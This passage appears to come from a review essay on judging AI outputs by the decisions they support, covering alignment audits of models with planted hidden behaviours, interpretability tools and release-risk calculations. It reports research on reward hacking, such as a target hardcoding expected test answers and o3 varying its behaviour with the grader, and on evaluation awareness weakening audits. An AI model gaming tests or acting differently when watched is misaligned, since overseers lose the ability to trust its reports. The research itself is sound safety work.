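The averages also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Half the models learned it from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Automated text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models, probably in part because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat. An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour arose can't tell which of these results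 to expect.

### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool reveals useful evidence but doesn't improve the investigator's success rate. In the value-of-information framework, this evidence has value for a rational agent but little behavioural value. A rational investigator could ignore a useless tool, so the fall in success rate from 35.5% to 22.3% with honesty steering must come partly from how the investigator responded to the tool.

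The investigator often used a tool poorly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered unautomated text completion, it never tried the tool. When it could prefill the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway. Automation helped by supplying many varied inputs without relying on the investigator's judgement.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Summaries of earlier tests were also distracting. Investigators that read them questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help with one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 runs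 instead of 17. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Another target became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

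The researchers had tuned several tools with a proxy that was easier to measure, the share of outputs that a judge who knew the true behaviour counted as evidence for it. They used it to choose the strength of honesty steering, while keeping the answers coherent. The proxy rewards outputs that point to the true behaviour but doesn't penalise those that point elsewhere, and a judge who knows the answer can't be misled by them.

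### What the success rate leaves out

AuditBench's success rate is a true-positive rate, because every target has a planted behaviour. The main results include no audits of clean models, so there is no false-positive rate or ROC curve.

The missing rate would matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a developer audits 1,000 models, 50 of which have a hidden behaviour, and the audit detects 58% of those 50.

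| False-alarm rate on clean models | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 9.5 | 75% |
| 10% | 29 | 95 | 23% |
| 50% | 29 | 475 | 6% |

The AuditBench results are compatible with every row. Running the same procedure on clean models wouldn't show which row is correct, because the instructions state that a planted behaviour exists, and an investigator who believes this will probably report something. It would be better to mix clean and altered models, tell the investigator that some are clean, and ask how confident it is that each has a hidden behaviour. Those ratings would give a ROC curve.

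With ten guesses per run, the audit resembles a free-response (FROC) reading of a scan. If the investigator used all ten guesses and only one could match, a success rate of 58% means an average of about 9.4 wrong guesses per run. Some of the wrong guesses may describe real faults, since Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove odd behaviour that Llama already had. Comparisons between tools are still fair in one respect, because every configuration had the same number of guesses.

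*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sorts the failures of auditing methods by type. A method that reports nothing is unhelpful, but one that confidently names the wrong behaviour can lead an auditor to investigate the wrong thing. Two methods with the same success rate can therefore waste different amounts of an auditor's time.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

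CHIVE, a method for studying behaviour that nobody planted, provides both true and false cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used it to find unexpected answers to ordinary prompts and then test their causes by editing the prompt. (Adam Karvonen also worked on SAEBench.)

In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first input, rounds down, and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9. Adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11, but Gemma said it was 2 to 9.

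The model made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the original names had caused the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, labelled it false if the change was at most 15, and excluded the rest. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought each edit worth testing. The final set for Gemma had 682 true claims and 612 false ones.

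A second AI model, the predictor, saw the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked either without tools or with one of three tools that read activations. These were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE). All three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours.

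| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

The figures are AUCs. No tool improved on the conversation alone, and this held for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight, but this didn't improve the results.

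The tools changed the predictor's answers, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. If its scores for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC was 0.81 without the NLA and 0.80 with it. The NLA therefore mainly raised the predictor's threshold for calling a claim true. A test with only true claims would have shown a 10-point loss in accuracy, and one with only false claims would have shown a 7-point gain.

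The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

Some descriptions were misleading. Gemma once had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, without being given a channel name. It chose "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

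The task has no direct use, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues intend it as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer. They barred the predictor from altering prompts or activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The negative result therefore doesn't cover steering.

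### Planted and natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues think their tools did better in earlier audits because planted behaviours leave unusual traces. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, the word may show up in its activations during an unrelated conversation, and an auditor only has to look for something out of place. In the randomNum example, the cause was already in the prompt, but the predictor needed to know whether the names mattered, and the tools rarely showed this.

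The tasks in the two studies also differ. AuditBench's investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, and thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. In CHIVE, the predictor is given a behaviour and a possible cause, and judges whether the cause is real. Karvonen and colleagues tested how hard it is to think of a cause for a known behaviour. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of four odd behaviours that researchers had previously explained using an interpretability tool. The models named the published cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are few, but they suggest that a tool adds less when an auditor already knows what needs explaining.

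The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. SAEs gave little benefit on average in AuditBench too, and activation oracles helped with only some kinds of target.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour in a model affects how well interpretability tools detect it. The researchers built 61 small "model organisms", which are models trained to have a certain behaviour so that it can be studied. The behaviours were harmless, such as preferring Italian food, and the researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The tools still did much better on some models than on others, and no planting method was consistently the easiest to detect. The tools often did worse when the researchers had worked the behaviour into the original training data instead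 of adding it afterwards. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

### Whether a planted model is a good test case

Researchers usually check a model with a planted behaviour by measuring how often it shows that behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers should also check that the behaviour appears only when its trigger is present, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its reasoning and activations still resemble those of the original model. In their example, two models each state false baking facts about 71% of the time, but one can no longer hold an ordinary conversation without repeating itself.

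To test whether such damage affects audits, Wang and colleagues trained models to have a medical bias, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor examine 163 of them. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, the more likely the auditor was to find it through conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79).

The link with the model's general abilities was less consistent. Among models with a racial bias, a tool that translates activations into words revealed more about the bias when the model had kept more of its medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, the same tool revealed less when the model had kept more of its conversational ability (−0.40). Damage to a model can therefore accompany easier or harder detection, so a single correction wouldn't make the results comparable. The damage may also not be the cause,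 since these are only correlations. All 163 models had a bias, so this audit doesn't provide a false-alarm rate either.

Some planted models don't even behave consistently. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the answers into incompatible positions. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the effective number of positions is

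e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

A model that never contradicts itself scores 1, and one that splits its answers evenly between two positions scores 2. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06. The planted models' average H, the natural logarithm of this score, was 0.10 to 0.85 higher, which multiplies the number of positions by 1.1 to 2.3. One model, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. An auditor who finds one of these accounts hasn't found a stable hidden goal, because the model doesn't have one.

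It isn't clear how to avoid this. Graham and colleagues restored consistency in a few models by mixing harmless examples into the training data. Wang and colleagues recommend against adding general chat data unless there is another reason to, because it made the model's written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's in all six of their comparisons.

Training mistakes can add unintended behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 of their early audit transcripts and found that some targets were writing the user's next message as well as their own. An error in part of the training data had caused this, so they corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an investigator could have reported this real fault and received no credit.

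### Language models as auditors

In all these audits, the auditor is a language model instead of a person. This allows the audits to be repeated, since people can't audit the same model afresh once they know its hidden behaviour. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. AuditBench has no human results for comparison, so it can't show whether the same tools would help people.

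Whether an AI investigator's results match those of people matters less if a developer plans to use an AI investigator anyway. The language model is then the actual observer, whereas the simulated patients in the Oxford study stood in for real ones. But the results may not apply to a different AI investigator. The one tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may need less help from automation.

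CHIVE shows how much a tool's effect can depend on the choice of model. With the NLA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell by 0.139, while GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.8's each fell by less than 0.01. A developer who tested the NLA with only one of these models would conclude either that it does serious harm or that it makes almost no difference, depending on the model.

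## Common findings and what they imply for alignment evaluation

The table sets the surface score beside the decision result in each of the nine cases.

| Output | Surface score | Decision | Observer | Figure of merit | Did the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised heart scan | RMSE, SSIM | Is there a perfusion defect? | Channelized Hotelling observer | AUC | No. Both scores improved and the AUC didn't |
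| Accelerated brain MRI | SSIM, NRMSE | Which image contains the dot? | Four trained readers | Share of correct choices | No. The scores favoured threefold acceleration, the readers twofold |
| Monsoon forecast | Accuracy for continental winds | When to sow | None in the benchmark itself | Errors, misses and false alarms for local rain | Up to two weeks ahead, but mostly not at a month |
| Summary of a baby's vital signs | ROUGE | Which actions to take | 35 doctors and nurses | Right actions minus wrong ones, as shares | No significant correlation |
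| Medical chatbot's advice | Exam questions | What is wrong, and where to seek care | 1,298 UK adults | Share of correct answers | Largely not |
| Answer trained for approval | Approval | Accept or reject the answer | 45 paid evaluators | Error rate | No. Approval and errors rose together |
| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Which answers to reinforce | Chatbot in training | Chatbot's later test scores | Only in identifying very bad reward models |
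| Explanation of a classifier's verdict | Faithfulness to the classifier | Is the review fake? | People hired online | Accuracy | Partly. Random highlights gave about 70% of the gain |
| Honesty steering in an audit | Share of outputs that count as evidence | What is the hidden behaviour? | AI investigator | Share of successful audits | No. The tuned tool lowered the success rate |

These results don't show how often surface scores mislead in general, because researchers have more reason to publish a disagreement than an agreement. Some of the same studies found close agreement. Word overlap predicted which summarising systems would help students answer questions, and a reward model's benchmark score predicted how well it could pick the best of 16 answers. In both cases, the surface score measured something very close to the task.

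### Causes of disagreement

Some outputs have lost information that the decision needs. For example, denoising shrank the difference between images of hearts with and without a defect, and no reader can recover from the image what the network removed. An evaluator can check for this loss by comparing how well a near-ideal observer performs on the data before and after processing. If the observer does worse after processing, the output has to change, for example through a training loss that includes the task.

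In other cases the output contains the information but the observer doesn't use it. The chatbots in the Oxford trial often mentioned a relevant condition that participants then left out of their answers. A more knowledgeable model may not help much with this, but clearer chatbot answers or practice with feedback might.

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of standard-dose liver CT scans with reduced-dose scans reconstructed by AI. Three readers rated the AI images higher for quality (3.6 out of 5, against 3.4), and the lesions in them had a higher signal-to-noise ratio. But the readers found only 136 of 161 liver metastases in the AI images, compared with 159 in the standard ones. Because the dose and the software changed together, the comparison can't show which caused the 23 extra misses. The cause matters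 because different software might keep the lesions if the AI removed them, but no software could restore them if the dose was too low for the scanner to record the information.

Delfino and colleagues also give an example of two images that lose the same information but aren't equally dangerous. They added a lesion to a brain scan, and at eightfold acceleration it disappeared from both a conventional reconstruction and an AI one. A radiologist would probably take the conventional image's poor appearance as a warning and allow for it. The AI image gives no such warning because it looks good enough for a diagnosis. Its RMSE is even better than that of a fourfold conventional image in which the lesion is still visible.

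Training can also fit a model's outputs to the habits of whoever judges them. When Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs that would pass simple tests, almost all the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work. Evaluators can detect this only if they know the right answer in each case. Even knowing the answers may not be enough with a model like the late version of o3, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned about the grader.

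A score may count the right errors but ignore what they cost. The AUC for the dry-spell forecasts was 0.70 both before and after a statistician corrected them, but a farmer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 lost money by following the uncorrected forecasts and did not by following the corrected ones. In this case, the evaluation should change first, by reporting misses and false alarms separately and applying the range of costs that users face.

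These causes can occur together, as in the Oxford trial, where participants both left out symptoms and ignored correct suggestions.

### When surface accuracy protects decisions

There is one kind of accuracy that protects every decision, whatever its costs. It concerns the probabilities that the observer holds after seeing the output. Let p(s) be the true probability of state s and q(s) the probability that the observer believes. The total variation distance between them is

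ε = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|

This is also the largest difference between an event's probability under p and under q. If the chance of rain is 40% and a farmer believes it is 60%, ε is 0.2.

Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Write U(a) for the true expected utility of action a and Û(a) for the expected utility according to the observer's beliefs. These can't differ by more than ε for any action, because moving a probability of ε from one set of states to another changes an average of numbers between 0 and 1 by at most ε. Let a be the action that the observer thinks best and b the action that really is best. Then:

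1. U(a) ≥ Û(a) − ε, because the two expected utilities of a differ by at most ε.
2. Û(a) ≥ Û(b), because the observer prefers a.
3. Û(b) ≥ U(b) − ε, because the two expected utilities of b differ by at most ε.

Together these give U(a) ≥ U(b) − 2ε, so the observer loses at most 2ε by acting on the wrong beliefs.

The limit can't be made any tighter in general. Suppose an event has a probability of 59.9%, but the observer believes it is 49.9% and must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. The observer bets against the event, which has a true expected payoff of 0.401, while betting on it would have 0.599. The loss is 0.198, just under the limit of 0.2. Most losses are further below the limit. The farmer who delayed sowing because of a forecast of 60% instead of 40% lost 10 units on average, on a scale where the worst outcome was a loss of 100,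 and the limit was 40.

A low average error over pixels or words gives no such protection, because it doesn't limit the error in the probabilities of the relevant states, and the proof requires such a limit. In the earlier example, erasing a lesion produced an RMSE of only 0.39 on a scale of 255. A reader who would have been almost certain that the lesion was there becomes almost certain that it isn't, so ε is close to 1 and the bound no longer excludes any loss. Conversely, making every pixel 50 grey levels brighter gives an RMSE of 50 but doesn't change a well-informed reader's mind, as long as no pixel reaches the top of the scale. In text, deleting "not" from a 200-word safety report changes 0.5% of the words and may reverse the decision.

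Prediction loss comes closer because it measures errors in probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, ε is at most √(D/2), where D is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value, in natural logarithms. If a forecaster's excess loss is 0.02, ε is at most 0.1 and no decision with utilities between 0 and 1 loses more than 0.2. For a language model, though, the lowest possible loss is unknown, and the excess accumulates over a long text. An excess of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens, which limits ε only to 1.58, a useless bound because ε never exceeds 1. The loss also measures errors in the probabilities of text continuations, whereas a person choosing a treatment needs the probabilities of diseases.

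Evaluators rarely know the true probability in a single case either, so they usually check calibration. The same proof works for a yes-or-no event if they group the cases by stated probability and use each group's actual frequency in place of the true probability. Someone who acts as if the stated probabilities were correct loses at most twice the average gap between probability and frequency, compared with someone who knows the frequencies. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) defines the worst loss from miscalibration over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and finds that the average gap overestimates this loss.

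Good calibration isn't enough for a good decision. If 5% of models are unsafe, an auditor who gives every model a 5% chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the developer tell which models are unsafe.

According to the same paper, the loss also grows in proportion to the payoffs. If the worst outcome is a million units below the best, the bound becomes two million times ε, so beliefs that are off by one percentage point could lead to a loss of up to 20,000 units. A small error in probability is therefore not reassuring when a decision might lead to a catastrophe.

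### Too many tasks, slow trials and other objections

Delfino, a researcher at the FDA, and four colleagues there argue that a general-purpose scanner has too many uses to test. Task-based studies take a lot of work, because someone has to establish the right answers and organise several readers. The results may hold only for the settings and software tested, and nobody knows whether they carry over to other tasks. Testing every task quickly becomes, in their words, "so burdensome as to not be feasible". The FDA therefore lets many imaging products onto the market for general use on the strength of laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality, usually without data on particular diagnoses. (The paper gives its authors' own views and doesn't represent FDA policy.)

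The argument is stronger for a chatbot, which people use for everything from recipes to legal advice. One response is to make claims only about tasks that have been tested. A scanner's manufacturer can seek approval for a specific task and supply evidence for it, and a chatbot's developer could likewise make claims about medical triage only after testing the chatbot on it. Other uses would remain untested, but users would at least know that. Evaluators can also test a sample of tasks, giving priority to those where errors are common or do the most harm.

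Delfino and colleagues want researchers to develop cheap measurements and validate them as substitutes for clinical tasks. This is reasonable if the validation covers the decisions people will use the measurements to make. The reward-model benchmark seemed to predict training results well only because the comparison included three reward models that the researchers had deliberately made worse.

A released model has countless uses, but whether to release it is a single decision, and the developer knows who will make it. An evaluator can therefore test whether an alignment audit helps with that decision without testing everything the model might do. The test is still difficult because "unsafe" covers many kinds of behaviour, and an audit that is good at finding flattery may be poor at finding sabotage. The evaluator has to list the kinds that matter and report results for each.

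Trials are slower than benchmarks, and AI models change quickly, but the Oxford team collected its data in only weeks. Researchers can also use one human trial to calibrate a cheaper observer, then use that observer for later models. The observer must reproduce the differences between outputs, which the FDA's calibrated network did only partly. In audits the observer is often already an AI model, so AuditBench could repeat each setup 896 times, though building test models with known faults is slow.

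People also disagree about utilities. Surface scores build in assumptions about them, since percentage correct treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and RMSE treats every pixel as equally important. Trying a range of losses, as Barrett and colleagues advise, at least makes the choice visible. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that people who choose among a limited number of actions can get much the same guarantees as from full calibration, whatever their losses, if the predictions meet a weaker condition that is easier to achieve. Someone deciding whether to release a model may have only three options, such as releasing, restricting or withholding it. A developer and a regulator with different priorities could then rely on the same predictions, though each would still need to decide how bad each error would be before choosing an action.

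A score based on decisions could also reward manipulation. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on their own and an AI adviser is right 90% of the time. If the adviser always sounds certain and everyone follows it, people's accuracy rises to 90%. If an update then reduces the adviser's accuracy to 60%, people's accuracy falls to 60% too, because they never learned when to trust it. The random highlights in the fake-review experiment worked similarly.

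Evaluators can catch some of this by comparing the output with a placebo and reporting separately on cases where the AI is wrong. They can also ask people how sure they are, since people the adviser has misled will usually be overconfident. None of these checks would catch an adviser that frightens people into a choice that happens to be right for them, if their beliefs about the result are accurate. Evaluators who consider that wrong in itself have to count it as a harm in the utilities or add a separate rule against it. The objection is therefore partly right, because people want more from an adviser than good decisions.

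### Releasing a model after an audit

For a release decision, the task is to judge whether a model is unsafe, and the population is the models that developers might plausibly release. The observer is the audit team, and the figure of merit is the expected loss from the decisions that follow.

Suppose that 5% of models are unsafe. The audit flags 60% of the unsafe ones and, wrongly, 10% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

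| | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Chance of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Clear | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |

A model that an audit flags is probably safe, although it is almost five times as likely to be unsafe as an unaudited model. A model that passes is slightly less than half as likely to be unsafe as an unaudited one.

Neither percentage is enough to decide whether to release the model. Suppose withholding any model, safe or unsafe, costs 1 unit, and releasing an unsafe one does L units of harm. Under the cost-loss rule, the developer should withhold a model when its chance of being unsafe is above 1/L. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 models under three policies.

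| Harm from an unsafe release (L) | Release all | Withhold flagged models | Withhold all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 185 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 525 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2,125 | 1,000 |

The audit is worth following when L is between about 4.2 and 44. Below that range, the developer should release even flagged models, because the loss from false alarms exceeds the harm that withholding those models would prevent. Above it, the developer should withhold every model, including those the audit doesn't flag. Depending on L, the audit can reduce the total loss by nearly half or not at all.

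A developer who puts L at 100 needs a better audit before releasing anything. With the same false-alarm rate, the hit rate would have to rise from 60% to about 83% to bring the risk after a clear result below 1%. If the two audits' errors were independent, a second audit of the same quality would nearly meet that target, since two clear results would leave a risk of 1.03%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a model that conceals something from one team of questioners may well conceal it from the next. A second audit that fails on exactly the same models as the first adds nothing.

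Real decisions have more options, such as a limited release or further investigation of flagged models. The larger problem is finding the rates to use in the calculation. AuditBench gives a 58% hit rate for its best tool, but only for planted behaviours, and gives no false-alarm rate. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of new models that are unsafe. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, the chance of a problem would be 5.7% after a flag and 0.4% after a clear result.

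The hit rate may also be lower for the models that matter most. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. One concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If this halved the hit rate in the example to 30%, a clear result would leave a 3.9% chance of a problem instead of 2.3%, but the audit report would look the same.

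### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers defend a release with a long written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed. It rated the risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at security specialists.

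In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written on behalf of METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) asked whether the evidence could support the conclusion that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

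How much a "low" risk rating should reassure a reader depends on the hit rate, meaning how often the methods detect a high risk when there is one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would rate the risk "low" in 95% of cases where it is low. If they would also do so in 80% of cases where it is high, the "low" rating reduces the chance of high risk only from 5% to 4.2%. If they would do so in only 10% of those cases, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Anthropic would publish the same rating either way, so a reader needs to know the hit rate as well.

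Anthropic offers four lines of evidence against severe misalignment that it hasn't noticed: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It says each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. This stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four are fairly independent. For example, if each is twice as likely to come out well for an aligned model as for a misaligned one, four independent results reduce the odds of misalignment 16-fold. If all four would miss the same kind of misalignment, they reduce the odds only by half. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which could weaken more than one line of evidence.

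METR agreed because a model that can't do catastrophic harm is safe in that respect even if it is misaligned. This argument gets weaker with each more capable model. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

METR (2026) had drawn the same distinction in May about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own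 tests of the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reviews hold the evidence to a higher standard than a surface check of, for example, whether a report covers every required topic. They still fall short of a task-based assessment because METR didn't measure how often the methods are wrong. The word "low" is also a poor guide to action. A developer with an L of 20 and a regulator with an L of 100 could both call a 2.3% chance that a model is unsafe "low", yet they would make opposite choices about the model. For the same reason, Aitken and colleagues sent farmers probabilities instead of instructions.

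Cotra (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026) argues that the field isn't ready for audits that only verify a company's safety claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants outside evaluators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators. Publication would also let readers make their own decisions when the consequences of a mistake differ for each of them.

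It wouldn't supply the missing error rates. To estimate those, a developer could test its whole assessment on a mixture of sound and altered models, as suggested earlier for audits. If the assessors also recommended whether to release each model, the developer could calculate expected costs as in the example above. The audit studies suggest that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured hit rate would probably be too high. Still, if an assessment missed half the planted faults, there would be little reason to trust it when it found no faults in an unaltered model.
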